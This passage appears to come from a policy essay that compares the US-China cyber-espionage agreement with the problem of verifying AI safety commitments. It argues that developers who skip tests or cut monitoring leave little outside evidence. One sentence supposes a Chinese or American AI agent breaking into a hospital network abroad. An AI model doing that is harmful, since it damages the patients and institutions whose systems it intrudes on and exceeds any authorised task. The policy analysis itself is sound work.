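FireEye's Christopher Porter told Politico that the agreement "definitely worked", but that its narrow terms had left Beijing other ways to help its companies at American competitors' expense. Pressure and the agreement together seem to have reduced hacking for a few years. The threat of sanctions probably mattered more than the twice-yearly talks, and the threat may have had less effect once the two countries were in a wider trade dispute anyway.

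AI safety would be harder to monitor than hacking. Victims of hacking have a reason to look for intruders and can hire a company like FireEye to examine their networks. Investigators could find similar evidence if a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's network, or an American agent into a Chinese one. But a developer that skips a test or cuts its monitoring leaves no damaged computers abroad for investigators to examine. Until something goes wrong, the developer's own staff are the best witnesses.
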